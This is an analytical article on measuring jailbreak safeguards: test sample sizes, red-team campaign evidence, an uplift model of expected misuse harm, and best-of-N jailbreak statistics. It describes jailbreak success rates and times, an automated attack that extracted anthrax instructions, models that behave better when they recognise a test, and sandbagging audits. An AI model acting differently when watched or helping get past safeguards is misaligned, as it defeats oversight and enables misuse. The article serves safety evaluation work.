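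When testers compare failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with either no failures or one failure favours the lower rate. They should expect about five failures at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. Finding one cuts the odds of the higher rate about sevenfold, and finding none cuts them about fourteenfold. Kaur's statement that a clean run carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure therefore compares two results that both favour the safer rate. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure does count against the model, raising the odds of the higher rate by about half.

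### When prompts resemble one another

All of these calculations treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Many test sets contain groups of prompts that someone made by rewording one request or filling in one template, and a model that resists one member of a group will often resist the rest. The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

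Suppose the developer's 1,000 attempts were 100 jailbreak templates with ten variations each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the 1,000 attempts provide as much information as about 526 independent ones, still more than the 341 needed. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 182, and the fall from 10% to 5% is barely significant; if ρ is 0.9, the fall is not significant.

Grouping also makes a test more likely to find no failures. In the extreme case where 520 prompts form 52 groups of ten and all ten prompts in a group always give the same result, a model that fails on 0.1% of requests has a 94.9% chance of showing no failures, compared with 59.4% if the results were independent.

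The size of the correction varies widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, had about 45 variants of each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9. Its design effect was about 40, so the correction raised the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, derived 10,709 prompts from 1,452 harms, but counting each group of related prompts once changed the main measured gap only from 0.82 to 0.80. A developer can't tell which case applies without knowing how the prompts are related.

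The simplest safeguard is to count each group of related prompts as one observation. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions on each of two traits, reworded each question six ways, and treated the result as 30 independent observations per trait, not 180. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), describes statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and how much each source of variation contributes.

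### Harms too rare for a fixed test set

The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. At that limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Even if the alternative were a model that never fails, cutting the odds tenfold at a rate of 0.001% would take about 230,000 clean prompts, more than twice that limit. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has good measurements.

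The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about budgets, but a program can generate prompts cheaply. Making that many prompts different from one another and checking the responses is harder. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a run of 100,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms. At a harm rate of 0.001%, the same run will contain one real failure on average, which has to be found among those false alarms.

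Some methods get around the limit by measuring more for each prompt than whether one response was harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its most likely response, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries.

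Sampling 10,000 responses per request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers altered each model's internal signals to make an unsafe copy that gives harmful responses far more often. They sampled from the copy and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A harmful response that the copy is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

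This requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but most outside testers do not. The estimate also covers only one request at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that the probability is low for another.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues addressed the variation between requests. They measured the probability of a harmful response to each of several hundred requests, looked at how quickly the highest probabilities rose as they added requests, and extended the curve to much larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later requests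 come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt. An error of up to tenfold is too large to confirm that a new version has halved the rate of harmful responses, but a developer could still use the forecast to anticipate a failure that had not yet appeared in testing.

### What a failed red-team campaign is worth

A skilled red team does not work through a fixed list. It studies the model's responses and changes its approach, and for rare harms this can be much more informative. Let q₁ be the chance that a whole campaign breaks a risky model and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is

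(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, this is 0.1 / 0.9, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. A developer would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get the same evidence from a fixed test that compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Kaur chose the values of q₁ and q₀ to illustrate the formula, and no one has measured them for a real red team.

A red-team campaign is valuable because it separates risky models from acceptable ones, and a high success rate against risky models does not by itself show that it can. If the red team also broke 85% of acceptable models, its failure to break a model would cut the odds that the model is risky by only a third. A campaign also counts as one trial even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because each attempt builds on the last. To get a second trial, the developer has to start again with a different team that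 has not seen the first team's results.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they already know is risky. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even if a red team broke the control in all ten of ten campaigns, the lower bound on q₁ at 95% confidence would be only 74%. With q₀ at 10%, a developer who used that bound could claim that the odds fell by a factor of about 3.5, not nine. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Red teams may also be worse at telling models apart than they expect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators looking for models that hid their abilities classified only one of five correctly, and two of five after gaining more access.

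Kaplan's experiments show how a positive control can reveal that a test misses real differences between models. He trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, so he knew which versions should score worse. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, the versions trained on harmful advice scored no worse than one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same versions scored steadily worse as the share rose. Without the controls, a tester who left reasoning on would have had no reason to doubt the good scores. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model to check that the test did not report a false difference. Developers could run both checks on their own jailbreak tests, though results from two small models do not show how larger ones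 would behave.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose the old and new versions would both give harmful responses to 10% of real attacks. If only the new version identifies half of the red team's attempts as tests, and it refuses all of those, the red team will measure a fall from 10% to 5% even though the rate for real attacks is unchanged. Testing with more prompts would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error.

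*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more often and got inflated safety scores. An obviously harmful request may prompt both the remark and the refusal. But the paper also cites experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to recognising a test changed the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests. However, Kaplan cites a study of reasoning models in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. In his own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the others, although he could not rule out an effect.

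Positive controls don't fully solve this problem. If the control model doesn't recognise the test and the new version does, the red team will catch the control and miss the new version. Kaur notes that q₁ will then be too high and a failed campaign will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

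## From bypassed safeguards to expected harm

Suppose the fall in the developer's bypass rate from 10% to 5% is real and misusers face the same odds as the red team. A misuser whose first attempt fails can try again, so the lower rate mostly delays that person. The delay prevents harm only if someone who would otherwise have succeeded gives up.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) turns this reasoning into a calculation of expected harm. It presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for a hypothetical developer. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the safeguards of leading models. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim was to find safeguard metrics that would let developers set thresholds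 for a given level of risk. AISI presents the method as one of several possible approaches.

The paper deals with novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who try to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. An effort counts as an attempt if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

### From red-team hours to evasion cost

The calculation starts with a red-team test that records time as well as successes. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests covering the stages of causing the harm. Each member of the red team then tries to get useful answers to as many requests as possible, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards), so a garbled answer gets only partial credit. Each person's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against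 time spent. The time a person needs to get a given number of requests answered is called the evasion cost.

Account bans would disrupt this test, because red-teamers who kept losing accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore switch bans off, tell red-teamers whenever they would have lost an account, and add the estimated time needed to replace it. A separate team measures this time by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a red-teamer gets 20 requests answered in 30 hours but would have lost four accounts, each taking five hours to replace, the adjusted time is 30 + 4 × 5 = 50 hours.

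The developer then combines the curves of all the red-teamers and extends them beyond the range that the team covered.

### The uplift model

The uplift model combines the evasion cost with estimates from specialists in the threat, who also draw on tests of what the model can do without safeguards. Its symbols are:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts a year;
- *D*, the expected damage from one successful attempt, for example in deaths or dollars;
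- *T*, the time a misuser invests in an attempt, which varies from person to person, with f_T(t) as its probability density (how common each length of time t is);
- p_none(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds if the misuser invests time t and has no access to the model;
- p_pre(t), the same probability with access to the model without safeguards;
- p_post(t), the same probability with access to the model with safeguards;
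- *Q*, the number of harmful requests a misuser makes per day with the unsafeguarded model;
- E(r), the evasion cost of r requests, which is also a random variable because some people find a jailbreak sooner than others.

The expected harm per year without the model is

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. It weights the chance of success at each length of time by how common that length is, which gives the chance that an average attempt succeeds. The expected harm with the safeguarded model is

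R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt,

and the uplift is the difference between them:

U = R_post − R_none.

The developer can't measure p_post directly, so the model derives it from p_pre:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Someone who makes Q requests a day to the model without safeguards takes r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same person needs E(r) more days to get the answers, so reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days. In this analysis, safeguards delay success without making it impossible, and they reduce harm because some people give up during the delay.

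### A worked example

Suppose misusers make 100 attempts a year. Success takes exactly 200 days without the model and 60 days with the unsafeguarded model. The time misusers invest follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 days, so the share still working after t days is e^(−t/50). About a quarter of them stop within two weeks, too soon for their efforts to count as attempts under the paper's definition, but none of those efforts would have succeeded.

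Without the model, only the people still working after 200 days succeed:

100 × e^(−200/50) ≈ 1.8 a year.

With the unsafeguarded model, everyone who lasts 60 days succeeds:

100 × e^(−60/50) ≈ 30.1 a year.

If safeguards add E days in total, the number is 100 × e^(−(60 + E)/50).

| Evasion cost (days) | Days needed to succeed | Expected successes a year | Successes added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
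| 0 | 60 | 30.1 | 28.3 |
| 1 | 61 | 29.5 | 27.7 |
| 2 | 62 | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| 40 | 100 | 13.5 | 11.7 |
| 80 | 140 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 140 | 200 | 1.8 | 0 |

Doubling the time needed to evade the safeguards prevents 2% of the successes if it goes from one day to two, and 55% if it goes from 40 days to 80. In both cases the developer could truthfully claim that the safeguards had become twice as hard to defeat. The reduction depends on how many days the safeguards add compared with how long misusers are willing to work. Each extra day removes about 2% of the remaining successes, so halving them takes 50 × ln 2, or about 35 extra days, whether evasion initially takes one day or 40.

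At 140 days, the model stops being useful to misusers because getting past its safeguards takes as long as the model saves. Above 140 days, the equation for p_post, taken literally, would imply that releasing the model reduces harm, because it assumes misusers keep trying to bypass the safeguards even when they could succeed sooner without the model. In practice, they would presumably stop using the model, and the uplift would be zero.

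The answer also depends on the shape of the distribution. If every misuser gave up after exactly 100 days, safeguards that took up to 40 days to evade would prevent no misuse, and safeguards that took longer would prevent all of it. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating this distribution by surveying threat experts, so one of the most influential inputs would be those experts' judgement of how patient attackers are.

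Some misusers find a jailbreak sooner than others by luck, and this variation raises the expected harm. Suppose half of them find one at once and the other half need 80 days. The average evasion time is 40 days, but the expected number of successes is (30.1 + 6.1)/2 = 18.1, not the 13.5 in the table. A developer who averages the red team's times before using the formula will therefore underestimate the harm, which is a good reason to treat E(r) as a distribution.

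### What halving the jailbreak rate is worth

To use a jailbreak rate in this model, the developer has to convert it into time. Suppose a misuser needs 120 answers (two a day for 60 days), each try takes five minutes, and tries succeed independently. At a jailbreak rate of 10%, an answer takes ten tries on average, so the 120 answers take 120 × 10 × 5 minutes, or 100 hours. That adds 12.5 eight-hour days of work to the project. Halving the rate to 5% doubles the added work to 25 days and lowers expected successes from 23.5 to 18.3, which prevents 22% of the harm. If each try took one minute, halving the rate would prevent about 5%.

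The same conversion turns a much larger proxy gain into a modest drop in expected successes. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. With 120 requests and five-minute tries, expected successes would fall by about a fifth, from 28.3 to 22.4. These rates cover only the models' own refusals. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account-level measures, so evading the safeguards probably takes more effort for both models than these rates imply.

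The conversion fails if a misuser finds a universal jailbreak, because that person can then get every answer with little extra effort. OpenAI gives this as a reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6. Serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and OpenAI argues that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the effort required would rise "exponentially". In the uplift model, it would rise only in proportion to the number of turns, unless a failure forced the attacker to start again. Either way, there is a strong case for worrying most about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI similarly argues that frequent refusals and bans would slow down work on biological weapons, because it expects an attacker to need repeated troubleshooting.

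### How long experts take to break safeguards

AISI measures the effort needed to bypass safeguards more directly, by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts got both models to answer requests for help with biological misuse. They needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first model, because a publicly known method worked. For the second, they had to develop a new method, which took more than seven hours.

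UKTN (2025), a technology news site, described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. That figure measures how much longer experts needed, and the effect on harm could be large or very small. In the worked example, the increase from ten minutes to seven hours is an increase from 0.02 to 0.9 of a working day. If misusers were as fast as AISI's experts, expected successes would fall only from 30.1 to 29.6. AISI expects novices to take far longer but doesn't put a figure on it. If they took 40 times as long, the time needed to evade the safeguards would rise from 0.8 days to 35, and expected successes would fall from 29.6 to 15.0. The same measured gain could therefore prevent 2% of the harm or about half of it, depending on how much slower novices are than experts, which the test did not measure. Novices who can copy someone else's jailbreak don't need the skill to develop their own.

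The gain also applies to one of the best-defended kinds of request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

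OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* is dated 23 April 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the model in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The earlier model took seven hours to jailbreak, but that test concerned biology rather than hacking, so the slightly shorter time does not show that safeguards got worse. In 2025, AISI had found jailbreaks much easier to find outside biology, so six hours may even be an improvement.

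Counting hours also leaves out preparation, such as the time spent building tools. A New York Times report, which The Indian Express carried as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes AISI experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. A misuser without that algorithm would need longer than the experts did, and one who obtained a copy might need hardly any time.

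None of these figures measures harm. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test does not capture whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. AISI also reports that its universal jailbreaks yield answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the loss of accuracy from jailbreaking, known as the jailbreak tax, seems small for these attacks. This result does not show whether a novice could act on the answers.

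A newer model may be more useful to an attacker who gets past its safeguards, which further complicates comparisons across generations. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The OpenAI models in the test lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, so the results concern p_pre and not evasion cost. Suppose a new model cuts the time an unsafeguarded attack takes from 60 days to 30, while better safeguards double the evasion cost from 20 days to 40. An attacker now needs 70 days instead of 80, so expected successes rise from 20.2 to 24.7 and harm increases despite the better safeguards.

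### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They admit that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

The boldest assumption is that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The equations use the same number of attempts, the same damage per success and the same distribution of patience whether or not misusers have access to the model. But access could tempt people who would not otherwise have tried, or help them do more damage, and either would raise expected harm above what the formula gives. The formula can also overstate expected harm, because identity checks and reports to the police may deter some people altogether, which a time penalty doesn't capture.

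Describing a model's help as days saved can also miss people who would never succeed alone. In an AISI study, non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one person in ten could do it with the internet, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about one in three. Some of those who failed with only the internet might have succeeded with more time, and some perhaps never would. The equations can represent people who never succeed, because p_none can level off below 1, but an estimate that gives everyone a finite number of days cannot. If half of the misusers in the worked example could never succeed unaided, the model would still add harm even if evading its safeguards took 140 days. The study bears on only one step of the route, because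 producing a virus takes much more than writing a protocol.

The calculation also assumes that misusers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unsafeguarded model, and only spend longer on them. A sensible misuser would adapt. Suppose the misuser spends 60 of the 80 days of evasion on one heavily guarded stage of the project, where the model's help saves only 20 days of work. Doing that stage without the model cuts the total from 140 days to 100 (the original 60 days of work, 20 extra days of work and the remaining 20 days of evasion), and expected successes are 13.5 instead of 6.1. Clymer and colleagues let the red team fulfil requests in any order, which makes the early part of the evasion curve a more cautious estimate. But the curve still includes the hardest requests if the calculation assumes that misusers need every request fulfilled.

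Attackers can also switch to another company's model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports on 1,500 attacks against each model, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58 to find, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro about $278. The testers found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so they put the cost for each above $14,200. A novice with close to $30,000 could afford even that lower bound, and almost anyone could afford to jailbreak the weaker models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the working jailbreaks came from material that a person could find online in about 15 minutes.

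If a rival model lets misusers succeed in 70 days, they have no reason to spend more than ten days evading the developer's safeguards, so there will be at least 24.7 successes a year however strong those safeguards become. To measure what a release adds, p_none has to include the help that people can get from rivals. The developer's uplift then reaches zero when evasion takes ten days, rather than 140, although the world is no safer.

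Clymer and colleagues also assume that nobody causes large-scale harm in less than two weeks. They concede that their argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough or where the harm comes quickly. Cyberattacks may be such a case. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's test network, which simulates a company, took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Breaking into a simulated company is not large-scale harm, but the speed of the run makes it hard to assume a two-week minimum.

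In the model, attempts are fixed in number, evenly spread over the year and independent of one another. If attempts instead tended to succeed or fail together, the worst years would be worse, but the expected number of successes would stay the same because it is the sum of the individual probabilities. The expected number would rise if one misuser posted a jailbreak that others could use. If that cut the time needed to evade the safeguards from 80 days to one for everybody, expected successes would rise from 6.1 to 29.5 a year until the developer responded.

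The last assumption is that misusers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to set this number at an upper bound. That is cautious when testing how quickly the developer patches jailbreaks, since the red team can then use each one for more requests before losing it. In the equation for p_post, though, an upper bound seems to make the estimate less cautious. If misusers need one answer a day but the developer assumes two, the calculation doubles the number of requests they must get past the safeguards. At a jailbreak rate of 5% and five minutes a try, the developer estimates that evasion takes 25 days instead of 12.5, and predicts 18.3 successes instead of 23.5. With a universal jailbreak the error disappears, because extra requests take almost no time.

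### Conservative inputs and false alarms

Because so many of the inputs are uncertain, Clymer and colleagues recommend choosing values that overstate the risk. Their red-teamers are more skilled than the average novice, earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company. They also learn the score of each answer when they submit it, whereas a novice might waste weeks on a wrong one. If the estimated risk is still acceptable, the developer can release the model without knowing the true risk.

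Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. Several cautious choices together can greatly exaggerate the risk. Suppose the best estimates are those of the worked example in which evasion takes 80 days, so that the AI model adds 4.2 successes a year. The developer then doubles the number of attempts to 200, raises the mean time that misusers spend from 50 days to 75, and halves the evasion time to 40 days. None of these changes is outlandish, but the model now appears to add 38.8 successes a year, about nine times as many. With a risk threshold of ten, the developer would withhold the model even though its expected harm was less than half the limit. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think using it is still generally better than having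 no risk model, and they want future work to make such evaluations reliable with less conservative assumptions.

Inputs that overstate risk can also make a gain look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the time a novice needs to evade the safeguards rises from 40 days to 80, but an expert red team is 40 times as fast and measures a rise from one day to two. The improvement prevents 7.4 successes a year, but the calculation based on the red team's times shows a reduction of only 0.6. Suppose instead that the novice's time rises from 160 days to 320, and the red team is twice as fast. It measures a rise from 80 days to 160, and the calculation shows expected successes falling from 6.1 to 1.8 a year. The true number does not change, because at 160 days the old safeguards had already made the model useless to these misusers. A developer who justifies a release by the size of an improvement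 therefore needs realistic estimates of evasion time before and after it, as well as a cautious estimate of the remaining risk.

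## Why the required gain differs between groups of misusers

The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues covers novices with less than $30,000. Released models may also be attacked by fraud gangs, government laboratories and teenagers who type one bad question. A fall in the jailbreak rate from 10% to 5% could prevent half of one group's successes and none of another's.

A misuse population is a group of would-be misusers who are similar in the traits that determine how much a safeguard hinders them. These traits include persistence, which is the number of times they will try before giving up, and skill, which affects how good each try is and what they can do with an answer. Money also matters because it buys accounts, computing power and other people's jailbreaks. Populations also differ in how many answers they need, since a fraudster may need one convincing email while someone making a weapon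 needs help at many stages, and in whether they have good alternatives, such as another company's model.

### Adding up the harm

Let an attempt be a whole project to cause harm, and a try be a single effort to get one request past the safeguards. The expected harm per year is then a sum over groups:

H = Σ a_g × P_g × D_g,

where a_g is the number of attempts that group g makes in a year, P_g is the chance that one of them succeeds, and D_g is the average damage from a success. A lower jailbreak rate reduces this sum only by reducing P_g, and the size of the reduction depends on the group.

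Take persistence first. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, someone who makes up to k tries gets an answer with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

To halve that probability, the developer has to lower q to

q′ = 1 − [(1 + (1 − q)^k) / 2]^(1/k).

Starting from a rate of 10% per try, this gives:

| Tries per person | Success at 10% per try | Success at 5% per try | Rate needed to halve success | Required reduction |
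|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 2-fold |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 2.85% | 3.5-fold |
| 500 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.14% | 72-fold |

The developer's gain halves the success rate among people who try once, reduces it by 27% among those who try 20 times, and would hardly change it among those who try 500 times.

To halve the success of a very persistent group that makes k attempts, a developer must cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.69/k, whatever the starting rate. If the group tries 500 times, a developer who starts at 10% needs a 72-fold reduction, but one who starts at 1% needs only about a 7-fold one. No single percentage improvement can therefore be the standard for all developers, even when they face the same attackers.

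The next table shows the calculation for three such groups, assuming that everyone who gets an answer goes on to cause harm. The numbers are invented, and the damage is in arbitrary units.

| Group | Attempts a year | Tries each | Damage per success | Harm at 10% | Harm at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Persistent | 100 | 20 | 5 | 439 | 321 |
| Determined | 5 | 500 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
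| Total | 1,105 | | | 1,539 | 1,371 |

Halving the jailbreak rate reduces total harm by 11%. Halving total harm would take a 37-fold reduction in the rate, or about a 3-fold reduction without the five determined attempts. So the required gain depends mostly on determined misusers, who make less than half a percent of attempts, and a developer will usually know less about them than about casual misusers.

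People also move between groups as models improve. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic said in September 2026 that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that lone individuals can now create threats they could not have created a year earlier. If that is right, some people who belonged in the first row of the table now belong in the second or third.

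Account bans reduce the number of tries (k) rather than the chance that each try succeeds (q). If bans limited the determined group to 20 tries each, with a 5% chance of success per try, their chance of succeeding at least once would fall from almost 100% to 64%. A red team that tested with bans switched off would still measure the same jailbreak rate as before.

The number of answers a misuser needs pulls the other way. Someone who needs r separate answers, and can make k tries at each, gets all of them with probability

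[1 − (1 − q)^k]^r.

A misuser who needs ten answers and tries 20 times for each has a 27% chance of getting them all at a jailbreak rate of 10%, and a 1.2% chance at a rate of 5%. Halving the rate therefore prevents 96% of successes, compared with 27% when the misuser needs only one answer. With 500 tries for each answer, it prevents almost none. A modest improvement in safeguards therefore works well against long and difficult projects, provided that the misuser needs a fresh jailbreak for each answer and isn't extremely persistent.

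### When one try is not independent of another

The formula for repeated tries assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed, but in practice some succeed often and others almost never do. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers attacks that must work on every one of k tries. If p is the chance that a particular request succeeds on one try, the expected rate of success on all k tries is the average of p^k over all requests, which can be much higher than the average success rate raised to the power k. For example, if half of the requests succeed 20% of the time and the rest never do, the average success rate is 10%. Squaring that average gives 1%, but two tries would both succeed 2% of the time.

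For attackers who need only one success, unevenness has the opposite effect, because many of their tries go to requests that will never work. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of success rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the jailbreak rate on one try. For large N, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N tries is approximately

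1 − C / N^α, with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The share of requests that still resist shrinks slowly if α is small, because many requests then have success rates close to zero.

Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 3.6, so the one-try rate is 10%. After 500 tries, 87% of requests have succeeded at least once, compared with almost 100% if tries were independent. A developer could cut the one-try rate to 5% in more than one way, and the rate alone doesn't show which. If the developer makes all requests roughly half as likely to succeed (α = 0.4, β = 7.6), 82% still succeed within 500 tries. If the developer instead makes many more requests almost impossible (α = 0.2, β = 3.8), 63% do. Halving the share of requests that succeed within 500 tries would take about a 40-fold reduction in the one-try rate with the first approach and about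 a 3.5-fold reduction with the second.

Feng and colleagues tested their formula with three attack methods against two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They made 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted how many requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it predicts that any request that failed all 100 tries will never succeed.

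Which attack is more dangerous can depend on who is using it. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a specially trained attack program did better on the first try than random changes to letters and capitals. The random changes overtook it by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained program. A developer who looked only at first-try success rates would have prioritized the attack that works less well for persistent misusers.

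The method assumes that repeated tries at the same request are independent and that misusers do not learn. A misuser who studies each refusal will probably succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who keeps losing accounts will probably succeed less often.

Persistence can also look more effective than it is, because each extra try gives the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success. A judge that makes this mistake on 1% of failed tries has a 99% chance of making it at least once in 500 failures. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, unchanged requests repeated several times appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The figure fell to 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review. A developer relying on the first check would have estimated the danger from persistent users at about twice its real size.

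### One jailbreak for everybody

Sharing jailbreaks is a more serious problem for the formula. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and whoever finds one posts it. The chance that at least one person finds it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Halving each person's chance lowers this to 39%. With 10,000 people searching, the same improvement gives almost no protection, lowering the chance only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

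Once a jailbreak is posted, someone who would have given up after one refusal can succeed as easily as the person who found it. The difference between casual and persistent misusers then largely disappears, at least until the developer blocks the method. Two jailbreaks can count equally in a red team's score even if one enables far more misuse than the other. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks unblock only minor behaviours while others unblock a wide range of harmful outputs, and that the field has no agreed way of describing their severity.

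The speed of the developer's response may matter more than the size of the original gain once misusers share a jailbreak. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its models every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. In one simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection, because novices need time to finish their projects. A developer who can respond within one month would therefore do so before the risk crosses the threshold.

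The three months come from example inputs, and the simulation assumes that the jailbreak's release does not change the number of attempts. This seems doubtful because a working jailbreak on a public forum could attract people who would never have looked for one. The delay also protects only against slow projects, since a group that needs just three answers and an afternoon will finish before the first update.

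### Forecasting what many requests will find

A persistent group can also reword its requests until one works unusually well. Jones and colleagues forecast the results of many requests from tests on far fewer, which provides a way to estimate how well the best wording will work.

They start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given request produces the harmful output on a single try. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 requests, Q(1,000) is roughly the elicitation probability of the most effective one. To reach larger n, they convert each probability p into a score,

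ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of n. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it, and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose that one request in 100 works at least 0.1% of the time, and one in 1,000 works at least 1% of the time. If p is the success rate of the best request, going from 100 requests to 1,000 multiplies −ln p by two thirds, from 6.91 to 4.61. If every further tenfold increase does the same, the best of 10,000 requests will work about 4.6% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 13%. Someone who sends a few hundred such requests will probably conclude that the model is secure, while an operation that sends 100,000 can expect to find one that works about once in eight tries.

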